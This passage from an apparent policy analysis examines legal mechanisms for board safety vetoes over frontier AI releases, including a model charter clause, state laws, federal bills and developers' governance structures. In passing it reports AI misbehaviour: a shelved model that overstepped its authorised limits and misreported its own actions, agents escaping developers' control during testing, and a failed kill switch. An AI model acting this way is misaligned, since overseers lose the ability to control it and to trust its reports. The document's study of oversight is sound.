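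Fan and Nguyen acknowledge that the committee would cost start-ups money they need for building models, but think the danger justifies it. That argument is persuasive for a company training frontier models, but much less so for a ten-person company adapting someone else's model to read invoices. A rule for start-ups would also not cover Google and Meta. A threshold based on what a company's models can do would make more sense than one based on the company's age, though a developer could still escape one state's law by reincorporating in another. It is also discouraging that the risk committees Congress required at American banks did not clearly reduce the banks' risk.

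### A model clause against a hostile board

Until a legislature acts, a developer that wants a durable veto should put it in the certificate and attach it to a special share. In plain words, the clause might read:

> The company has nine directors. The holder of the Safety Share elects three of them, who form the Safety Committee. Only that holder may remove them without cause or fill their seats. The company has no power to start a major training run, or to deploy or release a major new model, unless the committee has approved it in writing. If the committee has not answered, the company must wait. The committee may also order the company to withdraw a model. The board may overrule the committee only if seven directors vote to do so at a meeting. Management must give the committee and the holder of the Safety Share ten days' notice of each of these steps. The committee may hire lawyers and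 sue in the company's name, at the company's expense. Nobody may change this clause, whether by amendment, merger, conversion or any other means, without the consent of the holder of the Safety Share.

Suppose the chief executive and the other five directors want to release a model that all three committee members have refused. They have six votes and need seven, so they have to persuade at least one committee member. A resolution to dissolve the committee would have no effect, because the certificate outranks it. They also cannot add friendly directors to reach seven votes, because when a certificate fixes the size of the board, only an amendment can change it.

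The six might turn to the shareholders. Even with 90% of the ordinary votes, they could not amend the clause without the consent of the holder of the Safety Share. They could try merging the company into a new one with a different certificate, which is why the clause mentions mergers. In Elliott Associates v. Avatex (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court let preferred shareholders vote on a merger largely because their certificate used similar words. Shareholders whose certificate lacked those words had lost an earlier case.

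The shareholders might have more success removing the committee's members. Under Section 141(k), only the class that elected a director can remove that director *without* cause, so the shareholders as a whole could still try to remove a member for cause. Refusing a profitable release shouldn't count as cause, and the certificate could settle the matter by limiting cause to things like fraud or a serious crime.

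The six could also simply release the model. If management gives the ten days' notice, the committee has time to ask a court for a temporary order. If management releases the model secretly, the committee can ask the court to order its withdrawal, and the company can sue the officers for losses caused by the unauthorised release. Once the company has published the weights, only the lawsuit would be of much use.

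Or the six could sue, arguing that the clause takes too much power from the board. They would probably lose, because section 141(a) expressly lets a certificate give the board's powers to somebody else. But no Delaware court is known to have ruled on this kind of safety veto. The committee's members would also still owe duties to the company, so they would be safer if the certificate required them to consider only safety, as OpenAI's does for its directors' safety decisions.

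The clause is weakest if the hostile directors control the holder of the Safety Share, because they could then lawfully replace the committee or repeal the clause. The company should give the share to an organisation whose directors don't serve on the company's board or own its stock, and should bar the holder from selling it.

A developer would find all this easiest to adopt before it raises much money, because later it would need its existing shareholders to approve a limit on their own power. A board that already has authority to set the terms of preferred stock could create the Safety Share without asking them, but it would need their vote to fix the size of the board or limit the company's powers. If it created the share during a fight for control, shareholders could argue that its purpose was inequitable, as Hollinger International argued about Black's bylaws.

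## Laws and regulators that could stand behind the veto

A clause in the certificate of incorporation protects the veto only at companies that choose to adopt one. A law could require every large AI developer to have an internal veto, but none of the main rules on frontier AI does. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union expect large developers to have a written plan for managing severe risks, but leave each company to decide who, if anyone, can refuse a release.

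### What the rules say about internal governance

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", as well as its "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". A committee that must approve every release would satisfy the governance requirement, but a compliance manager who reports to the chief executive probably would too.

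New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks, to oversee these developers. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban.

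Illinois's SB 315 largely follows the California and New York laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The framework it requires must address internal governance (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The law's main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party from 2028, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other states requires.

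The EU comes closest to asking for a risk committee. Under the safety and security chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), a company should give oversight of severe risks to a board committee or another suitable independent body. A senior executive who doesn't also run research or product development, such as a chief risk officer, should monitor how the company manages those risks. Companies that sign the chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but they don't have to let the committee make that judgement.

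| Rules | Internal governance | Maximum penalty | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework must describe it | $1 million per violation | No routine audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer must publish a framework | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | New state office |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Framework must address it | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yearly audit from 2028 |
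| EU Code of Practice | Board committee or independent body oversees risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

The EU Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. A company can be fined for breaking the EU's AI Act, but it can comply with the Act without following the Code. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company can meet the expectation of board oversight with a fairly weak body. For EU purposes, OpenAI assigns this oversight to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and a parent company can normally replace a subsidiary's directors.

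In the United States, the nearest thing to a national rule on board committees is a promise in an accord that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it calls for an independent board committee to receive reports from internal teams and auditors and make sure that the company fixes the problems they find. That description does not include a power to refuse a release. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to "aim" for a committee meeting by 31 January 2027.

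Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). But a law that simply copied the accord would require companies to have the committees without requiring them to obey the committees' refusals.

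### Breaking a published promise

A veto can still gain legal force indirectly. California's Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If the framework promises that the company will release no frontier model without the safety committee's approval, and the chief executive releases one anyway, the company has broken state law. But the duty covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and according to Anthropic, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less.

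SB 53's fine alone is unlikely to deter a developer. If a new model would bring in $220 million a month, the earlier estimate for a large OpenAI release, the maximum penalty for one violation equals about three hours of sales. SB 53 also doesn't provide for a court order to stop the release. The European maximum is larger, at three per cent of a year's sales, or about $800 million at OpenAI's second-quarter rate.

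Company law may be the bigger worry for directors. Delaware courts usually defer to directors, but not when directors knowingly have the company break the law for profit. In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company with a long record of safety violations, the Court of Chancery wrote that Delaware law "does not charter law breakers". A board majority that could otherwise overrule its committee would therefore take a real risk by ignoring a veto written into the company's framework.

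The majority could get round this by changing the framework first. SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a material change and its justification, so a board could apparently delete the veto, release the model the next day and tell the public weeks later. The framework should therefore state that any change to the veto needs the committee's consent and takes effect only 30 days after publication, so that skipping those steps would also be a violation.

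The Attorney General also has to find out about a violation before acting on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The law protects employees who manage the risk of serious incidents if they report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation. A safety engineer who saw a model released without the committee's approval could use this protection, but an outside director on the committee probably could not, because outside directors are not normally employees.

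Those employees can also report anonymously inside the company, and the company must share the reports every quarter with its directors, except any director whom a report accuses. California's text already contains this provision, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as an Illinois addition to California's approach. The reports give a committee information that does not depend on the chief executive, though a quarterly summary would usually arrive too late to stop a particular release.

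### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute over SB 53 tested whether a company's own framework could bind it, though the dispute concerned safeguards rather than a veto. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

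OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said it needed the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, that this model lacked such autonomy, but said it had no definitive way to measure it.

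The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for working autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI had instead explained its reading in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another advocacy group, didn't think the original wording was ambiguous.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. SB 53 would give OpenAI a partial defence, because a misleading statement is not a violation if it was reasonable and made in good faith. That exception does not cover a failure to follow the framework. To defeat that charge, OpenAI would need a court to accept its reading of the framework.

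If a company's framework requires the committee's approval for "major" releases, management can decide that a particular model isn't major and publish its reasoning on launch day. The veto clause should let the committee interpret the clause's wording, and should bar the model's release until the committee has done so.

### An incentive to promise less

SB 53 doesn't require a company to include a veto in its framework, but it can penalize a company that includes one and then ignores it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law requires little more than adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to keep its strictest promises out of the framework.

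In May 2026, three months after the complaint, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework, which it designates as its framework under California's law. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". It is unclear whether the complaint contributed to this split. A company could have innocent reasons for one, such as wanting to experiment with new safety rules without turning each into a legal duty.

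The split still matters for the veto because the legal framework doesn't include the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release. The committee appears there only as a body that sees material changes to the document "for oversight". The legal framework does refer readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI makes deployment decisions. California could argue that this makes the appendix part of the legal commitment, and OpenAI could reply that it is only background. Even if California won, OpenAI would not break the Preparedness Framework by releasing a model while the board was silent, because the framework gives the board a power to block releases, and silence doesn't block one.

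A company that moves a promise to another document still faces some legal risk. SB 53 bars materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. A company that advertised a committee veto it did not intend to respect could therefore be breaking the law.

Legislators could reduce the incentive to promise nothing by requiring every company to state in its framework who can refuse a training run or release, what happens if they don't reply, and who can remove them. A company could still say that nobody can refuse, but it would have to say so publicly. A stricter law would remove the incentive by making the committee's approval compulsory.

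### The federal bills

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. As they describe the bills, none requires an internal veto.

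Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain a government licence before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards, but the government could still block a model. Both bills rely on independent organisations to test models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully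 automated AI research.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders, which could strengthen an internal veto. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. If a committee had refused the evaluations in writing and management had run them anyway, the refusal would have been very useful evidence for the plaintiffs.

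Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. But the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately.

### Combining a government block with an internal veto

Neither a board nor its shareholders can reverse a government refusal. The government can also hold rivals to the same standard, which removes much of the disadvantage of waiting alone. But a government refusal may come too late. A licence for releases would not have covered OpenAI's July evaluations, and evaluators who test models before internal deployment might have missed them too. An internal committee can stop a training run as soon as it sees a worrying log.

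The government's power also depends on its staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that a proposed federal testing requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with every frontier release. It suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. Officials may also approve a model for reasons unrelated to safety, such as fear of falling behind China, so a committee that can still refuse is a useful safeguard.

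The rules for human research offer a way to link the committee's veto to a federal licence. The law could bar a developer from applying for a licence until its committee had approved the release, and the committee could still refuse after the licence was granted. The application would include the committee's reasons and any dissent. A chief executive who wanted to bypass the committee would then have to lie to a federal agency, which is a crime. The law could also require the company to tell the agency within a day if the board overruled the committee or removed one of its members, so that the Secretary could consider an emergency order before the model was released.

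The committee and the agency might each become less careful because the other is also checking, as several reviewers inside a company might. The government's evaluators should therefore record their own conclusions before they read the committee's.

### What an auditor would need to see

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as part of a shift from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work. An auditor testing a veto should first use computing and deployment records to list every large training run, internal deployment and release, because the committee's minutes leave out any decision that never reached it. If the list has 18 entries that needed approval and the committee approved 15, the company has to explain the other three. The auditor should also compare the time of each approval with the time the work actually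 began.

A year without a refusal proves little. If 5% of proposals deserved refusal and the committee caught every one, there would still be a 46% chance that it refused none of the 15 proposals it reviewed in a year. Over five years and 75 proposals, that chance falls to about 2%. Even five years without a refusal could mean that management withdrew the bad proposals before a vote, which would be a sign that the veto was working. The auditor therefore also needs the early drafts, to see whether the committee's questions led to extra tests, tighter conditions or a later launch.

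The auditor could also run a drill in which the committee vetoes a mock release and the auditor checks whether the company's launch system still lets staff go ahead. A veto built into the release software is stronger than one that depends on somebody remembering an email, but even built-in controls need testing, as OpenAI's failed kill switch showed in September. Private interviews with directors and safety staff could reveal pressure that isn't in the records, such as a hint that a committee member who vetoed a release would not be reappointed.

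Illinois's auditors will check compliance with the law's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, so they might have little to check at a company that did not promise a veto. The developer also hires the auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in commercial ethics review, although the law screens auditors for conflicts. Under the White House accord, the auditor's findings go to the board committee. That works if management is ignoring the committee, but not if the committee approves everything without reading it. In that case somebody outside the company has to see the findings, and the Illinois law's rules on publishing audit reports could be more useful than its fines.

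## Who has the last word at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers

No American law specifies who can block a release, so each developer has made its own arrangement. At OpenAI, a committee of part-time directors can stop a release that the chief executive wants. At most of its main rivals, executives make the final decision, and directors are either told beforehand or have no specified role.

### How OpenAI's committee became independent

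OpenAI's board gained the power to reverse release decisions in December 2023, a month after it dismissed Sam Altman and reinstated him within days. In May 2024 it created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Carrier Management (2024) reported that Altman led the committee with three other directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and that it would make recommendations to the full board. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, thought it should help "streamline product development while maintaining accountability". The committee was a weak check on Altman because he could argue against a recommendation there and then vote on it again at the board.

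The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes and recommended, among other things, that it become more independent. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced the change that September. Altman and Taylor left the committee. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, served alongside D'Angelo and Seligman. Company leaders would brief the four members on the safety tests for each major model.

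The committee would also have the authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. That wording leaves it unclear whether the committee's four members could delay a release if the other directors disagreed. By February 2025, OpenAI was describing the power as the committee's own, but in a short policy update that may have left out the full board's role.

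In September 2024, OpenAI also promised to build a single safety framework, approved by the committee, with clear criteria for launches. It is unclear whether this became the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, under which the chief executive or a delegate decides on changes. If it did, the committee seems to have lost its say over the rules, though the board can still step in.

### What the attorneys general secured

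The committee's power gained legal backing when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have opposed the plan in court. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Attorney General Rob Bonta secured concessions after investigating for a year and a half. California wrote them into a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware made similar commitments a condition of not objecting. The Delaware Department of Justice announced these terms on 28 October 2025:

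- The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit's board and does not move to the company.
- It oversees safety and security processes for developing and deploying models, at OpenAI and at the affiliates it controls.
- It can require safeguards and can go as far as stopping a release, including one that the risk thresholds would allow.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest.
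- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors get.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair, must not serve on the company's board.

The third term lets the committee act on dangers that the thresholds miss. For example, a model could pass every test for help with weapons or hacking and still deceive its users. The committee could refuse to approve it without showing that the model had crossed a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, so management couldn't overturn the refusal by disputing the interpretation of a test result.

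The duty to consider only the mission protects a refusal after the committee has made it. As Not For Private Gain explained in November 2025, the attorneys general defined "safety and security issues" to include every action and decision of the committee's members. If the committee halts a release, the company's directors may not consider the lost revenue when they respond. But OpenAI's mission is to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and a useful model has benefits, so a director who wanted the revenue could still argue, and probably would, that a faster release would serve the mission.

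The published terms do not settle what happens if the committee says nothing. Its power to halt a release seems to be a blocking veto, but Not For Private Gain reports that the memorandum also refers to a contract giving the committee a right to approve the company's safety and security actions. If the company must obtain that approval before acting, the committee's power is much stronger than a blocking veto. Neither the contract nor the nonprofit board's resolution setting out the committee's authority is public.

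A second gap is that the terms do not make clear whether the committee can stop a training run or an internal test. The committee reviews how OpenAI develops its models, but the strongest step the terms mention is halting a release. The committee could argue that stopping a run or test is a safeguard it may require, and OpenAI could reply that the committee's power ends with releases. A committee limited to releases could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

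Kolter told the Associated Press that the new agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). He said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", and that its concerns ranged from biological weapons to the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. He would not say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes, because its proceedings were confidential.

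### Two formal requests for delay

Six months later, on 12 May 2026, Kolter testified under oath in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had brought over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. According to the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

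This is the best public evidence that a board committee has held up a frontier model. If a request for data before the "final review" informally delays a launch, management must be waiting for that review, at least some of the time. In practice, the committee's approval seems to have been close to required, whatever the contract says. If management agreed to wait only as a courtesy, though, it could presumably stop.

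The testimony does not show whether the committee could impose a delay that management opposed. Kolter described two requests for delays, and management agreed to both. Management may have found the committee's reasons persuasive, or the delays too short to contest. The models, the dates and the length of the delays are not public, so the requests may have come before the 2025 agreements. The number of releases the committee had reviewed is also unknown. Two delays in ten reviews would suggest a much more active committee than two in a hundred, although a good committee might need few formal delays because management fixes problems before going to it.

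### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but it has not said who made the decision, which makes the case a much weaker test of who has the last word there. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) attributed the choice to OpenAI as a whole. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and the other whether it accurately reported its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

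The simplest explanation is that Altman or a delegate made the decision, as the Preparedness Framework provides, and nobody was overruled. The SSC may also have asked for a delay, as it had at least twice before, or management may have expected it to and withdrawn the model first. The committee's silence is weak evidence against these possibilities, because it keeps its proceedings confidential.

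OpenAI's management scrapped Astra 6.1 voluntarily, even though the decision was expensive. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came just before DevDay, OpenAI's event for developers, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Investors had also been reacting badly to talk about safety problems. Jackson gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit but thinks that relying on private companies to keep making such decisions is "idiotic". A commenter replied that only a model's creator can decide not to release it, but in the drug industry, regulators can also block a product's release.

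OpenAI shelved the release but kept the underlying model. According to Jackson, the company planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on that model while it worked on the faults. A veto over the release alone would also have let OpenAI keep the model and build on it.

### The compliance review of September 2026

A few weeks before OpenAI shelved the model, two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, published a review of how well the company was keeping its promises to the attorneys general. The groups had criticised the restructuring from the start, and Not For Private Gain, their joint project, still calls it "a major loss for the public". But they rated five of the 20 commitments they reviewed as compliant, including the SSC's power to halt releases, for which they relied on Kolter's testimony. They rated three as potentially noncompliant and eight as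 "presumed compliant", which mostly means that nothing public suggests a breach, so outsiders cannot really check those eight.

By December OpenAI had closed only one of the gaps, by appointing a second director who sits on the nonprofit's board alone.

| Issue | The review, early September 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract giving the SSC its approval right | Unpublished | No published text known |
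| Overlap between the boards | Nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also on the company's board | Nine of eleven |
| Second director on the nonprofit's board only | Not yet appointed | Paul Christiano, from 9 September |
| Staff to support the SSC | No public sign of any | No such hires known |
| First annual report on the mission | Due soon | A year has passed, but no report is known |

OpenAI could settle the first issue by publishing a few pages of the contract. It may have ordinary reasons not to, such as commercial terms elsewhere in the contract, but it could leave those terms out. Until it publishes the pages, outsiders can't tell which actions need the committee's approval, how long the company must wait for an answer, or who decides whether an action concerns safety. The review also asks OpenAI to confirm that the contract would survive a stock market listing.

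The overlapping boards are harder to fix. When nine directors of the nonprofit also run the company, they supervise themselves. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements, accepts that OpenAI met the minimum requirement by appointing Christiano but calls the nonprofit's board "overwhelmingly conflicted".

The same overlap affects the SSC. If none of its four earlier members has left, Christiano's arrival makes five, and three of them (D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman) also sit on the company's board. They could outvote Kolter and Christiano if the committee decides by majority. The three are outside directors, not employees, and the agreements bar them from considering shareholders' profits on safety matters. But a committee with three members who sit only on the nonprofit's board would be noticeably more independent, and the agreements require only two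 such directors on the whole nonprofit board.

According to *Not For Private Gain*, six of the ten directors it reviewed have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Only one of the six, D'Angelo, is on the SSC. He is chief executive of Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that he has a personal stake in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreements. These interests don't show that he has voted for the wrong reasons, but a bank or an ethics board would normally expect a member to disclose them and perhaps step aside. It is not public how the SSC handles them.

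Kolter confirmed at the trial that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. The hires it has announced work mainly on grants and general operations. In September it still had no chief executive. The agreements require the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, so cost shouldn't limit its staffing.

Borrowed staff would be of limited help, because they would be checking the work of colleagues and bosses they would later return to. Even two or three analysts who answered only to Kolter could read the raw records of a training run and tell the committee what management's summary had left out. The review asks OpenAI to publish how much money, staff and model access the committee gets, so that outsiders can track changes from year to year.

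Those numbers would belong in the annual report. The agreements require OpenAI to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and the restructuring closed in late October 2025. No report seems to have appeared by early December 2026, though OpenAI may have published something under another name or be counting the deadline differently. The review calls for the report to state when the SSC used its powers, how it learned of safety incidents and what it did about the Hugging Face break-in. A paragraph on each would answer most of the open questions here, including the one about GPT-6.1 Astra.

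### OpenAI's side and Christiano's appointment

OpenAI presents the nonprofit's role differently. At the trial Taylor, who chairs both boards, said the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have been describing oversight. It's also reasonable for safety work to happen at the company, which has the models. Still, he didn't mention the SSC, as he might have if he regarded it as a central part of the structure.

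The company can also point to the committee chair's sworn statement that management accepted both of the committee's formal requests without complaint. After the break-in, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. The outside testers in OpenAI's November pilot could supply much of the independent information that the committee seems to lack, although it is unclear whether they report to the committee.

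Christiano's appointment is the strongest point in OpenAI's favour. He led its alignment research from 2017 to 2021, helped develop training on human feedback, and founded the Alignment Research Center. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, described him as "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate" and said that its governance is stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also remains an adviser at the US government's AI testing body, where he recuses himself from anything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

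Christiano's own account suggests that he is not a token appointment. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He stressed that these numbers express his beliefs and do not come from a precise model. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that developers can improve safety on their own, by slowing down if necessary. He added that the other committee members were taking the problem seriously.

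As one expert on a committee of five, Christiano can't win a vote alone, but he can ask questions that a director from banking or law might not think of. Kolter described the committee as exerting influence mainly by asking for more data, so a member who knows which data to ask for could make it considerably more demanding. Christiano also asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That standard is sensible but difficult to apply to the committee because of its confidentiality.

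### California goes to court

Bonta, one of the two officials who negotiated the agreements, has since sued both OpenAI and the nonprofit. He filed the case in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper oversight and failed to follow its internal policies. It also says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

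In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He added that the company takes misalignment seriously and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The case relies on California's laws on public nuisance and unfair competition. Bonta could have good tactical reasons for using them, since they let him seek penalties and a court order without proving what an unpublished contract requires. But the suit may therefore end without a judge interpreting the SSC's powers. It still shows that an attorney general is prepared to take OpenAI to court over safety, which should make the company more cautious about ignoring the committee.

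Some of the 80 incidents may have been trivial. If OpenAI reported the serious ones to the SSC, the committee either let the testing continue or had no power to stop it. If OpenAI did not report them, the chair's right to receive safety information was of little use here. Evidence in the case could show which of these is true, unless the case settles first.

### Anthropic's two executives

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) notes that leading AI companies all claim to "benefit humanity" and quotes very similar mission statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies' release procedures are much less similar.

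Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, staff write a report on what a new model can do and, if it may have crossed a threshold, another on the safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide together whether to proceed. If they decide to proceed, they share the decision and their reasons with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, before acting on it. Anthropic has since revised the policy, most heavily in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause and began to rely more on regular public risk reports, so details of the 2025 procedure may no longer apply.

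Under that version, the officer's duties included approving training and deployment, and two people had to approve each decision. But the policy did not protect the officer from dismissal by the chief executive, so the officer's refusal alone would not be binding in the sense used here. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A founder is harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, but Kaplan also has a large stake in the company and helps lead the research he is supposed to judge, which is the same conflict of interest that a head of research has under OpenAI's guidelines for training runs.

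The trust and the board could learn of a release before it happened, but neither had to approve it. A board can normally order its chief executive to stop a release, so notice that comes early enough gives it something like a blocking veto. The 2025 version set no minimum notice period, so a message sent an hour before a launch would apparently have satisfied it, though there is no evidence that Anthropic has ever done this. The trust's main power is to choose directors, which is far too slow to stop a particular model.

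Anthropic did better than OpenAI on public reporting in 2026. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* assesses the company's progress towards its charter, starting with whether the technical problems of AI safety are being solved, and ends with a commentary from the trust. Anthropic plans to publish such a report every year. This gives the trustees a regular chance to object in public, but a report that the company writes about itself does not replace a veto.

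### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a stronger default than OpenAI's. Under the September 2025 version, once a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, Google may not make it generally available until an internal governance body has judged the safety case adequate. That version also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. An earlier version named several such bodies, including the company's AGI Safety Council. Their members work for Google, and the framework gives the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, no part in the decision. A council can hold a model back by not approving it, but the executives above the council can presumably change its members.

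Microsoft uses a similar procedure with fewer layers. Under its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, staff who recommend deploying a model must argue that its safeguards are adequate and that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision and don't need approval from anyone outside management.

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of the same month, the company should not release a model it considers high-risk, and should stop developing one whose risk is critical, until it has reduced the danger. Senior decision-makers inside the company review the assessments that determine a model's risk category. These rules are strict, but they work only if the model is classified correctly, and the people who classify it ultimately answer to the same chief executive as the people who want to launch it.

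xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, is the vaguest about authority. It makes members of staff, called risk owners, responsible for reducing particular risks, but does not clearly name who can refuse a release.

| Developer | Who decides on a release | Directors' part in that decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or delegate | The nonprofit's SSC can halt it |
| Anthropic (2025 version) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust hear beforehand |
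| Google DeepMind | Internal governance body | None specified |
| Microsoft | Executives for AI governance, or their delegates | None specified |
| Meta | Senior decision-makers | None specified |
| xAI | Not clearly named | None specified |

The boards of these companies keep their general authority over management, so the last column does not mean that directors are powerless. Alphabet's board could already order Google DeepMind to withhold a model. But it would first have to learn that there was a decision to make, and then overrule managers who had no duty to wait for its decision.

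In December 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to manage risks from AI, rated twelve developers' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It used 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Only three of the twelve had oversight by a board-level risk committee.

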